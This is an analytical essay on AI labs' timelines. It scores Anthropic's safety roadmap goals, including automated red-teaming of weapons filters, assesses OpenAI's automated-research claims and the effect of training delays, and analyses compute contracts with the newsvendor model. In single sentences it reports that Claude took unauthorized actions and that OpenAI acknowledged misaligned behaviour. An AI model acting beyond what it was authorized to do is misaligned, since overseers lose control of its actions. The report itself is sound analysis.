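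| Automated red-teaming | Feb 19 | Jan 1, 2027 | Moderate | Finished Oct 6 |

Red-teaming means attacking your own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic pays outsiders for jailbreaks, and its goal was an internal red-teaming method that found at least as much as all of them combined. It compared an automated system with the outsiders on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It needed one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

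This is the most convincing result in the table, because Anthropic had said in February how it would judge success. However, the comparison left out chemical weapons, which the original goal covered. Finishing 87 days early may also mean the date was cautious. Anthropic had warned that this was a research problem whose progress would be hard to predict, so an error of three months in either direction is not surprising.

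For its secure environment project, Anthropic wanted to learn what its work would look like under extreme security, for example on networks cut off from the internet. It gave itself 43 days for a first phase, which consisted of an inventory of the parts needed and a rough analysis of costs and timelines. With ten days left, it postponed the deadline by four and a half months so that the same people could work on broader security improvements. By then it also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, though it had set physical security aside, and it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments in the near future.

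Anthropic's view of what was feasible had reversed in about five months. If the company had canceled the project in May because of those doubts, it would have had no prototype in October. Like the surveys and designs for a London river wall, early work of this kind takes few resources.

The constitution is Anthropic's public description of how its models should behave. Anthropic kept the document up to date and now routinely measures how well its models follow it. But the company tested its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed.

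### Scoring a goal that has changed

Anthropic's policymaker goal was to publish ambitious proposals by July 1. The document that Anthropic says fulfills this goal, its Advanced AI Framework, is dated June 2026. Anthropic replaced the goal with two new policy goals after that work was done, so the replacement doesn't count against the company.

The secure environment should count as missing its original target but meeting the revised one. The constitution goal was partly met, then withdrawn eighteen days after its deadline. Dropping a check that finds nothing is sensible, but it doesn't make the abandoned part of the goal a success. As with the bottle firm's sales target, the score depends only on the original wording and date.

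By that rule, Anthropic met five of its seven goals on time, if we count the security projects, which it recorded as done one day after the target. This is weak evidence, because a company with an even chance of meeting each target would do at least that well 23 percent of the time. Two of the five goals it met were to write an internal report and to choose projects, which are much easier to finish by a given day than a research problem.

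The stated confidence levels can't be scored. "High" applied to two tasks due within six weeks, and "moderate" to one early success and most of one retired goal. If Anthropic gave each goal a probability, readers could compute a Brier score, though they would need dozens of goals for the score to mean much.

Anthropic also grades itself and can rewrite the goals at any time, though it has promised to try not to make them less ambitious simply because it can't carry them out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the arrangement a plan of action rather than a set of commitments and concludes that it rests on trust. The archive somewhat reduces the need for trust because it preserves the old wording and dates. An outside reviewer with access to unpublished evidence could reduce it further by grading the goals in the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report that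 looks back on roadmap progress.

### The goals still open

| Open goal | Set | Target | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate attacks automatically | February 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 10 months |
| Keep central records of AI development and have AI analyze them | February 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 10 months |
| Broad security improvements | February 2026 | July 1, 2027 | 16 months |
| Proposal on outside evaluators who work inside labs | October 19, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | 2 months |
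| Policy framework for the pace of AI development | October 19, 2026 | January 15, 2027 | 3 months |

The three goals from February have kept their dates. Mowshowitz listed the same dates when the roadmap first came out, and they also appear in the copy Anthropic published in May. In October Anthropic expanded the security goal to include the physical security of data centers and the security of its computing platforms, but left the date at July 1. The pace framework goal is easier to meet than it sounds, because Anthropic can either publish a proposal or explain why it decided not to.

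In February the roadmap covered the next sixteen months. By early December it covered less than seven, because its last date was still July 1, 2027, and both October additions were due before then. Like the bottle firm's budget in October, it is a fixed plan whose horizon shrinks as time passes. That matters if any safeguard needed in late 2027 takes more than seven months to build.

The roadmap also forecasts the danger. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expected to have accomplished most of its goals by then, but the several it named do not include the broad security improvements, which are due up to six months later. If early 2027 is a serious possibility, the roadmap should list which of those improvements have to come first.

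Some of the year's largest changes were not on the roadmap. After Claude took unauthorized actions, Anthropic paused some of its training and moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also gave pretraining researchers security work. The reassigned teams had no fixed return date and could return only after meeting security criteria. For an urgent repair, criteria work better than a fixed date, because with a date people would have returned whether or not they had fixed the problem.

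### OpenAI's dates for automated research

Labs also publish dates for capabilities. In October 2025, OpenAI said it expected its AI to be able to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. The Information singled out this prediction, made by Pachocki, as very specific.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on September 6, 2026, that the company had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices.

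Those figures measure use, which can rise because the tools are good or because management wants people to try them. The success rates are more relevant to the goal. They generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and a task of a few days is several times as long. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and says the pace of research as a whole won't rise as fast as these numbers.

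Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. The same is true of Anthropic's roadmap. OpenAI's claim has some support from outside the announcement, though not from outside the company. In July the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. OpenAI probably met its goal under a reasonable reading of "intern". It might not have met a stricter one, such as a system that a supervisor could leave alone for three days, and only a definition published in advance could have settled which reading applied.

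OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards the second goal. It set the March 2028 date 29 months in advance, beyond the range in which forecasts of AI capabilities have been much use. Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI that could replace a lab's researchers to arrive during 2027. A safety team that treated March 2028 as the arrival date could therefore be a year late, though the date may be a good target for the people building the system.

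The announcement gives no matching date for safety. OpenAI admits that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full self-improvement, and says it can't assume that safety work will keep pace. Fortune (2026) reported both the figures and this admission. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that the announcement came one day after the company acknowledged another incident of misaligned behavior.

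In July 2023, OpenAI formed a "superalignment" team and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. The team's two leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it, ten months into the plan. The plan ended well before anyone could test the technical forecast behind its four-year horizon. A long safety plan also depends on the organization continuing to fund it, which is hard to predict too.

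### A six-week delay that buys a few days

The pretraining delay that Amodei announced on November 30, 2026 runs for at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the announcement as a sequel to a September essay calling for a slowdown. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision and calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

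The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 percent of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research at the company continues during the delay.

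OpenAI's experience in August shows how this can happen. The company restricted work on Astra after finding signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the training workloads OpenAI analyzed, the computing power used for that class of model fell by 59 percent over the next week, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic might likewise have just finished one round of pretraining and be moving on to the next stage anyway. Nobody outside Anthropic can rule this out.

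Even so, the two or three days are a poor measure of what the delay is for. It gives Anthropic's security team at least six more weeks before there is a new model to protect. That helps a lot if the missing safeguard takes five weeks, but not much if it takes seven months.

Anthropic is also trying a waiting period, under which it will not use a new frontier model for capabilities research until 14 days after the model is ready. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates if a lab kept to such a rule throughout.

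| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

A short wait for every model delays superintelligence more than a longer delay to one stage of one model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They used the same model of progress, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. They also point out that these waits would fall short of the extra year or two Amodei had hoped pacing would provide.

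### How long safety projects last

Organizations that study AI safety from outside the labs also have to choose planning horizons. Mowshowitz put the time between model releases at about two months. The table shows how many new models would appear during a project at that rate.

| Project | Length | New models in that time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of one section of a Risk Report | 9 weeks | 1 |
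| Main phase of MATS, a program for new safety researchers | About 10 weeks | 1 |
| METR's work inside Anthropic on the pace of research | 11 weeks | 1 |
| OpenAI's 2023 safety fellowship for graduate students | 1 year | 6 |
| The superalignment plan | 4 years | 24 |

Government bodies work on both short and long horizons. Britain's AISI has tested models shortly before their release. ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, began a multiyear £59 million program in 2024 to develop mathematical guarantees for the behavior of AI systems.

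The wait for results is also longer than the grant itself. Suppose a funder takes three months to decide, the research takes a year, and writing it up takes two months. The results will come out 17 months after the application, when the models in the proposal will be eight releases old.

### Plans written for short timelines

In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, asked in *What's the Short Timeline Plan?* what labs would do if AI that could replace their top researchers arrived by 2027. He worried that no detailed plan was public. The first layer of his own sketch covered measures that need no scientific breakthrough, such as keeping a model's written reasoning readable, monitoring the model, and protecting it from theft. The second covered deeper research, such as work on understanding what goes on inside models. Almost two years later his date still looks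 plausible, so a lab that had followed the sketch would not regret it.

More recent plans try to gain time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that labs disclose how they use their computing power, have an auditor verify the figures, and then cap the share that goes to making models more capable. In an illustrative disclosure, that share falls from 64 to 19 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. The paper appeared in mid-November, six weeks before the assumed start, which leaves very little time to appoint auditors and persuade the labs. Larsen and Dean don't expect a year to be enough, so they want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

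How long safety research should take depends partly on how much time measures to slow AI development can add. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, because the field is more than a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. If Amodei is right, much of the important work could fit into the next two years, but if Lifland is right, no number of ten-week projects will be enough unless governments first slow AI development.

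### Short projects and long ones

A ten-week project can study a model that people are still using. If a new model makes the question obsolete, the researchers lose ten weeks at most and can choose their next question with better information. Forecasts of particular AI skills are poor even a year ahead, so designing a three-year study of today's models means guessing which of their weaknesses will still exist. Safety organizations therefore have good reason to do most of their testing in short projects.

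But some safeguards can't be ready in ten weeks. A secure data center or a mathematical method for proving that a system will stay within limits may take years, and ten consecutive short projects can't replace one long one if each has to produce its own publishable result. An organization that starts only what it can finish before the next model will never have these safeguards, even if the danger is many years away.

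Suppose a funder thinks a three-year safeguard project has a 40 percent chance of being ready in time, and could spend the same money on short projects that are certain to be. The long project is the better choice if its success would do more than 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as much good as the short projects. That threshold is high for another benchmark but probably low for protection against government-backed thieves, because several small security improvements may achieve nothing if one weak point remains. The calculation also undervalues long projects that produce something useful along the way, as the secure environment did.

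A funder can plan to support a three-year project but commit money one year at a time, so it can stop if the danger arrives early or the method stops making sense. However, researchers who can't count on renewal will tend to propose work that fits into a year. The funder could reduce this problem by promising six months' notice before any cut, though it would then spend some money on projects it no longer believes in.

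Long projects should also depend as little as possible on the details of current models. Anthropic's automated red-teaming project took about seven and a half months from when the goal was set, long enough for three or four model releases. It was still useful when it was finished because it produced a method for testing filters, which worked on three generations of them. The method also shortened a search from weeks or months to a day or two, so every later test can be short.

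## Compute contracts: commitments that outlast the forecasts

AI labs' contracts for computing power run much longer than a three-year safety project. Some of Anthropic's obligations run to 2045, although forecasts of AI capabilities are of little use beyond about two years. Like the bottle firm with its factory, the company has to order computing power long before it knows how much it will sell.

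### Why labs order compute years ahead

A lab needs chips and a building with enough electricity to run them. A chip factory takes several months to turn a blank wafer into a finished processor, but a large new connection to the power grid can take several years. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), an empty field can't replace a site with power, where the developer already has the grid connection, permits and equipment. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* that Broadcom, which is making OpenAI's first custom chip, expects land, power and building shells to determine when the new capacity comes into use.

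The lead time therefore depends mostly on how much someone has already built. In May 2026 Anthropic rented capacity in SpaceX's existing data centers and began receiving it within weeks. A deal it signed with Microsoft in November 2025 starts a year later. It has also ordered Google's AI chips, called TPUs, for delivery between 2028 and 2031 (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

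The parts of a data center with the longest lead times cost less than the chips. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* describes a planned campus in West Virginia that would cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for processors. On a campus like this, a lab could secure the land, power and buildings first, for about a third of the cost, and order most of the chips a year or two later with better information. Similarly, London's flood planners ask councils to reserve land for walls that may never be built.

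Waiting is usually valuable when a decision is hard to undo, but a lab that delays a compute contract may lose the capacity to a rival. Nvidia's chief executive has said that supply meets only about 70 percent of demand, according to 鲍 and 张. Anthropic got its place on the West Virginia campus after Microsoft withdrew from a letter of intent.

### What Anthropic owes, and what its customers owe it

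On November 10, 2026, Anthropic amended the filing for its share offering and reported $900.9 billion of obligations, mostly for computing power. The table uses figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The yearly averages assume payments are spread evenly within each period.

| Period | Obligations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 – September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
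| October 2027 – December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 – 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Half of the total falls due more than four years after the filing. The heaviest bills come earlier, from late 2027 to 2030, and average $117 billion a year. That is about 1.7 times Anthropic's revenue at the time of the filing, which was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year. Compute and infrastructure took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue that quarter (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). To keep that share while paying those bills, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, about three times its third-quarter rate.

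Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the past year, so tripling is plausible, but its customers have committed to very little of that future revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue. That is less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate, and the company's obligations are about 83 times as large.

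This comparison makes the position look worse than it is, because customers who are free to leave have mostly stayed and bought more. The retention figure in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) implies that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much in September as a year earlier. Anthropic is also offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts reduce the mismatch, but Anthropic gives up some revenue per customer to get them.

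The commitments that make up the $900.9 billion are also not equally binding. They include an estimated $451.2 billion for leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not started by September 30, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a post from a little-known site that tracks these contracts. This nearly equals the amount due by 2030, but only by coincidence. Anthropic can terminate some of the leases, and others depend on the landlord obtaining money or permits.

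The contracts with the three big cloud companies are much firmer. By early November, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends only $80 billion with Amazon, it will generally owe the other $30 billion. It can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the problem, though it can also cancel any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver.

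All three contracts end by 2036, so the payments due in the 2040s are probably rent for data centers. A building stays useful much longer than the chips inside it, but a lab that signs a 20-year lease is still betting that it will want that much electricity in that place long after its current models are obsolete.

### What OpenAI owes

OpenAI has signed slightly more than Anthropic, but outsiders know much less about the terms. AIStockWire counts contracts at face value, including deals whose stated value is an upper limit, and leaves out most data center leases.

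| Signed compute contracts, November 14, 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $671.5 billion | $730.4 billion |
| Marked non-cancelable | $441.7 billion | None |
| Partly cancelable | $218 billion | $42.4 billion |
| Everything else | About $12 billion | $688 billion, terms not disclosed |

Anthropic looks less flexible in this table partly because it had to publish its contract terms to sell shares. OpenAI has made no public filing of its own and may be just as firmly bound to pay. Its $688 billion in commitments consists of about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon. Two days after the count, OpenAI added a six-year deal for 457 megawatts of AMD chips, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). That is about 8 percent of the capacity in its Oracle contracts.

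OpenAI's spending plan differs from these contracts and has changed a great deal. In February 2026 the company told investors it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Hess (2026) reports in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* that the figure was $750 billion by July. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a company presentation from the same month listed $856 billion, although that number may also cover other infrastructure. The end date stayed at 2030, but the planned amount rose by at least a quarter in five months.

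The research firm Bernstein estimates that the contracts OpenAI has disclosed would cost $614 billion by 2030 if everything arrives on schedule (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). OpenAI may therefore still be free to drop between $136 billion and $242 billion of its plan, unless it has signed contracts that nobody has reported. Bernstein expects the yearly bill to peak at $184 billion in 2031. OpenAI starts paying only when capacity arrives, so construction delays would postpone the bills.

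### How much to order before demand is known

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor buys papers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one, and can't return the rest. Let Cu be the cost of having one paper too few, which is the lost profit, and Co the cost of having one too many. If F is the probability that demand will not exceed the number already bought, one more paper is worth buying as long as

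(1 − F) × Cu > F × Co

The vendor should therefore buy up to the level of demand at which F = Cu/(Cu + Co). If a newspaper costs $1 and sells for $4, each paper the vendor is short costs $3 in lost profit (Cu), and each unsold paper costs $1 (Co). F is then 3/4, so the vendor should buy enough papers to meet demand on 75 percent of days.

Suppose a unit of compute costs a lab $1, and the lab loses the whole dollar if the unit sits idle. Anthropic earned $1.72 for each dollar of compute in the third quarter. If an extra unit earned as much as the average one, each unit the lab was short would cost it 72 cents. If the lab could always buy the missing units later at a higher price, each would cost it only the difference in price. The table shows how far up the range of possible demand the lab should order in each case.

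| What happens when a unit is missing | Cu | Co | Order up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab loses a sale worth $1.72 | $0.72 | $1 | 42nd percentile |
| Lab buys late at 50% extra | $0.50 | $1 | 33rd percentile |
| Lab buys late at 25% extra | $0.25 | $1 | 20th percentile |
| Lab buys late at 11% extra | $0.11 | $1 | 10th percentile |

These figures are only a rough guide to what a real lab should do. Part of its compute trains future models and earns nothing yet, so the next unit may not earn the average return. A customer who can't get service may also leave for good, in which case a missing unit would cost the lab more than one sale.

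### Why Anthropic plans near the 10th percentile

According to EconoTimes, Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile.

If Anthropic got this figure from the newsvendor rule, then Cu/(Cu + Co) = 0.1, so an idle unit costs nine times as much as a missing one. That ratio is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's business. Being short a dollar's worth of compute would cost it only 11 cents, so either extra compute earns almost no profit or Anthropic can always buy more at short notice for about 11 percent extra. But Anthropic wrote in its November 2 filing that its short-term compute "costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts.

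Amodei's explanation fits a solvency limit much better than the newsvendor model. He mentioned both of the newsvendor's risks, that too little capacity could send customers to competitors and that too much could leave Anthropic without enough revenue to pay for it. But he did not say that an idle unit costs nine times as much as a missing one. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans around the low-growth scenario so that it can still meet its obligations if demand falls short. On this reading, the company wants about a 90 percent chance of being able to pay.

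The newsvendor rule handles bankruptcy badly because it assumes that every idle unit costs the same. A lab loses only the rent on its first idle rack, but once many racks are idle, one more might bankrupt it.

The two readings also lead to different compute orders when a lab raises money. Suppose a lab has a 10 percent chance of earning less than $60 billion next year and spends $20 billion on things other than compute. With no savings, it can promise $40 billion for compute and still have a 90 percent chance of being able to pay. If it raises $30 billion, it can promise $70 billion. Under the newsvendor rule, the extra money doesn't change the order, because it doesn't change the cost of a missing or idle unit.

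Anthropic has behaved roughly as the solvency reading predicts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and AIStockWire traced $245 billion of compute commitments that Anthropic signed or amended after June. This is weak evidence because Anthropic's revenue was also growing quickly, and under either rule it would then order more compute.

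A 90 percent chance of being able to pay is not very reassuring if the company takes the same risk every year. That figure also depends on estimating the 10th percentile correctly. Managers tend to make their ranges too narrow, so growth may fall below their 10th percentile more than a tenth of the time. For a contract that runs to 2036, the lab would need to estimate the 10th percentile of its revenue that year, which nobody can do with any confidence.

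### How labs shorten a commitment, and what it costs

A lab that can't forecast ten years ahead can try to make shorter commitments, most simply by buying compute for short periods. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, equal to about half its total compute and infrastructure bill. It has not disclosed how much extra it paid to buy short-term, but paying 12 percent less for that compute would have eliminated its $567 million operating loss for the quarter. A company that plans for low growth should expect bills like this, since demand will exceed its plan most of the time.

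An exit clause shortens the commitment in a long contract. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that the original deal was for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either side could end it on 90 days' notice. By October, Anthropic had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives. Zinner reports that the notice periods can now start only after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another. If Anthropic left as soon as it could, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December 2026 onwards, a small part of the $120.5 billion.

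SpaceX can also use the exit clause. It owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and in a filing quoted by Willison (2026), it describes using the same group of data centers for its Grok models. If compute becomes scarcer, SpaceX may want the capacity back just when Anthropic needs it most. The clause protects Anthropic from paying for chips it can't use, but makes its supply less secure.

How much a lab should pay for such a clause depends on how likely it is to use it. Suppose a fixed three-year contract costs $100 million a month, or $3.6 billion in total. A flexible one costs $125 million a month, but the lab can leave after the first year. The flexible contract costs $1.5 billion if the lab leaves then and $4.5 billion if it stays, so it is cheaper on average if the chance of leaving is more than 30 percent. A lab close to its solvency limit might reasonably buy the flexible contract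 at a lower chance, because it would save money when money is short.

Staged orders work like a series of exit clauses if the lab can cancel the later stages, but some arrangements that look staged don't allow this. Epoch AI describes a company that borrows money to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic. Its lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the amount they have at risk never far exceeds the value of the equipment they could seize. This protects the lenders, but Anthropic has still committed to lease the systems for five years. Similarly, Anthropic's right to cancel undelivered parts of the Microsoft deal protects it from late construction but not from weak demand.

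Leasing spreads out the cost, but it shortens the commitment only if the lease is shorter than the life of the asset. A five-year lease on chips that are useful for five years binds a lab about as long as buying them would. Leases on buildings can also give the tenant the option to stay longer. Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies Anthropic, has a ten-year lease at a site in New York State with two options to extend it by five years each, so it can keep the building for 20 years while committing to only ten.

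Someone else has to bear the risk that the lab avoids, and will want to be paid for it. Broadcom has promised to cover up to $29 billion of losses if Anthropic stops paying for the TPU systems. Lenders with that protection accept 5.75 percent interest on the largest part of the debt, while those without it want 8.5 percent. On $10 billion of debt, the 2.75-point difference would come to $275 million a year, but Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that difference, because the protected lenders also get their money back first.

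Anthropic can also postpone its chip rent by paying with notes instead of cash. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of these notes at 9 percent compound interest, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If the interest compounds yearly, $1 billion of rent postponed for five years becomes $1.54 billion. Paying with notes leaves Anthropic more cash today but makes its commitment larger and longer.

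A lab can also resell what it doesn't need, as SpaceX does. If a lab could resell an idle unit for 60 cents, the cost of having one too many would fall from $1 to 40 cents. With a missing unit costing 50 cents, the lab would then order up to the 56th percentile under the newsvendor rule, instead of the 33rd. But the lab may overestimate that resale price, because it will most want to resell when demand for AI is weak, and other labs will probably be selling then too. SpaceX found a buyer when compute was scarce.

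### Whether fixed bills push labs to release models

Suppose a lab's tests suggest that its next model needs three more months of safety work, and the delay would cost $2 billion in lost sales. The lab has to pay for its data centers whether or not it releases the model, so in principle the size of that bill shouldn't affect the decision. But it does matter if the lab might run out of money, or if its investors and managers are afraid that it will.

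Some pressure of this kind is reasonable to expect. Anthropic wrote in its October filing that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Google may provide up to $20 billion more in financing, but this depends partly on revenue targets, so a long delay could reduce both Anthropic's sales and its access to money. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, but also notes that Anthropic did not plan to slow down on its own.

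Anthropic is less likely to face immediate pressure because it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice the $70.7 billion due in the following year. The table gives a rough estimate of how long that money would last if growth stopped, assuming that Anthropic pays all its obligations on schedule and that its other cash costs stay at about $5.7 billion a quarter.

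| Revenue after September 2026 | Money lasts until about |
|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter rate | Early 2029 |
| Falls by half | Mid-2028 |
| Stops completely | End of 2027 |

The estimate leaves out new financing. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would bring in $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. If revenue stayed constant, that would pay for roughly another nine or ten months.

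Anthropic could therefore easily afford a delay of a few weeks. Suppose revenue would otherwise grow 47 percent in the next quarter, as it did in the third, and a six-week delay pushed the whole growth path back six weeks. Revenue that quarter would be about $4 billion lower, which is 3 percent of Anthropic's cash and investments. The loss would grow in later quarters if Anthropic never caught up, but the company would still be far from insolvency.

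Anthropic delayed its next training run less than three weeks after it reported $900.9 billion in commitments, which is direct evidence that large commitments don't prevent every delay. It is weaker evidence that they don't prevent costly delays, because Anthropic continued other research and kept selling its existing models. A lab that pauses one model can usually find another use for the chips, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra in August.

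A pause of a year or more would be much harder to afford, especially after 2027, when the yearly bill rises to about $117 billion. If rivals kept releasing better models, customers who can leave without notice might switch to them, and Anthropic could need new financing when it had the least to offer investors. A lab with no long contracts would face the same competition, but the contracts add to the pressure because the lab can't cut its largest cost as its sales fall.

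OpenAI may have less room to delay releases. According to Stan, it expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in from 2026 to 2030, even though it expects annual revenue to grow from about $36 billion to $350 billion. It therefore has to keep investors confident every year, and a long safety delay could make them reluctant just as its bills are growing. No public evidence, including this forecast, shows that either company has released anything too early because of its contracts. Such evidence would be hard to find, because a lab under financial pressure could always give other reasons for a release.

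A lab can prepare for a long pause when it signs the contracts. It could keep a reserve, although covering six months of Anthropic's compute bills at the 2028–2030 rate would take about $59 billion, less whatever Anthropic's existing models still earned. It could also negotiate the right to postpone deliveries during a safety pause. That right should be cheapest before the supplier has bought the chips, which is another reason to commit to the land and power first.
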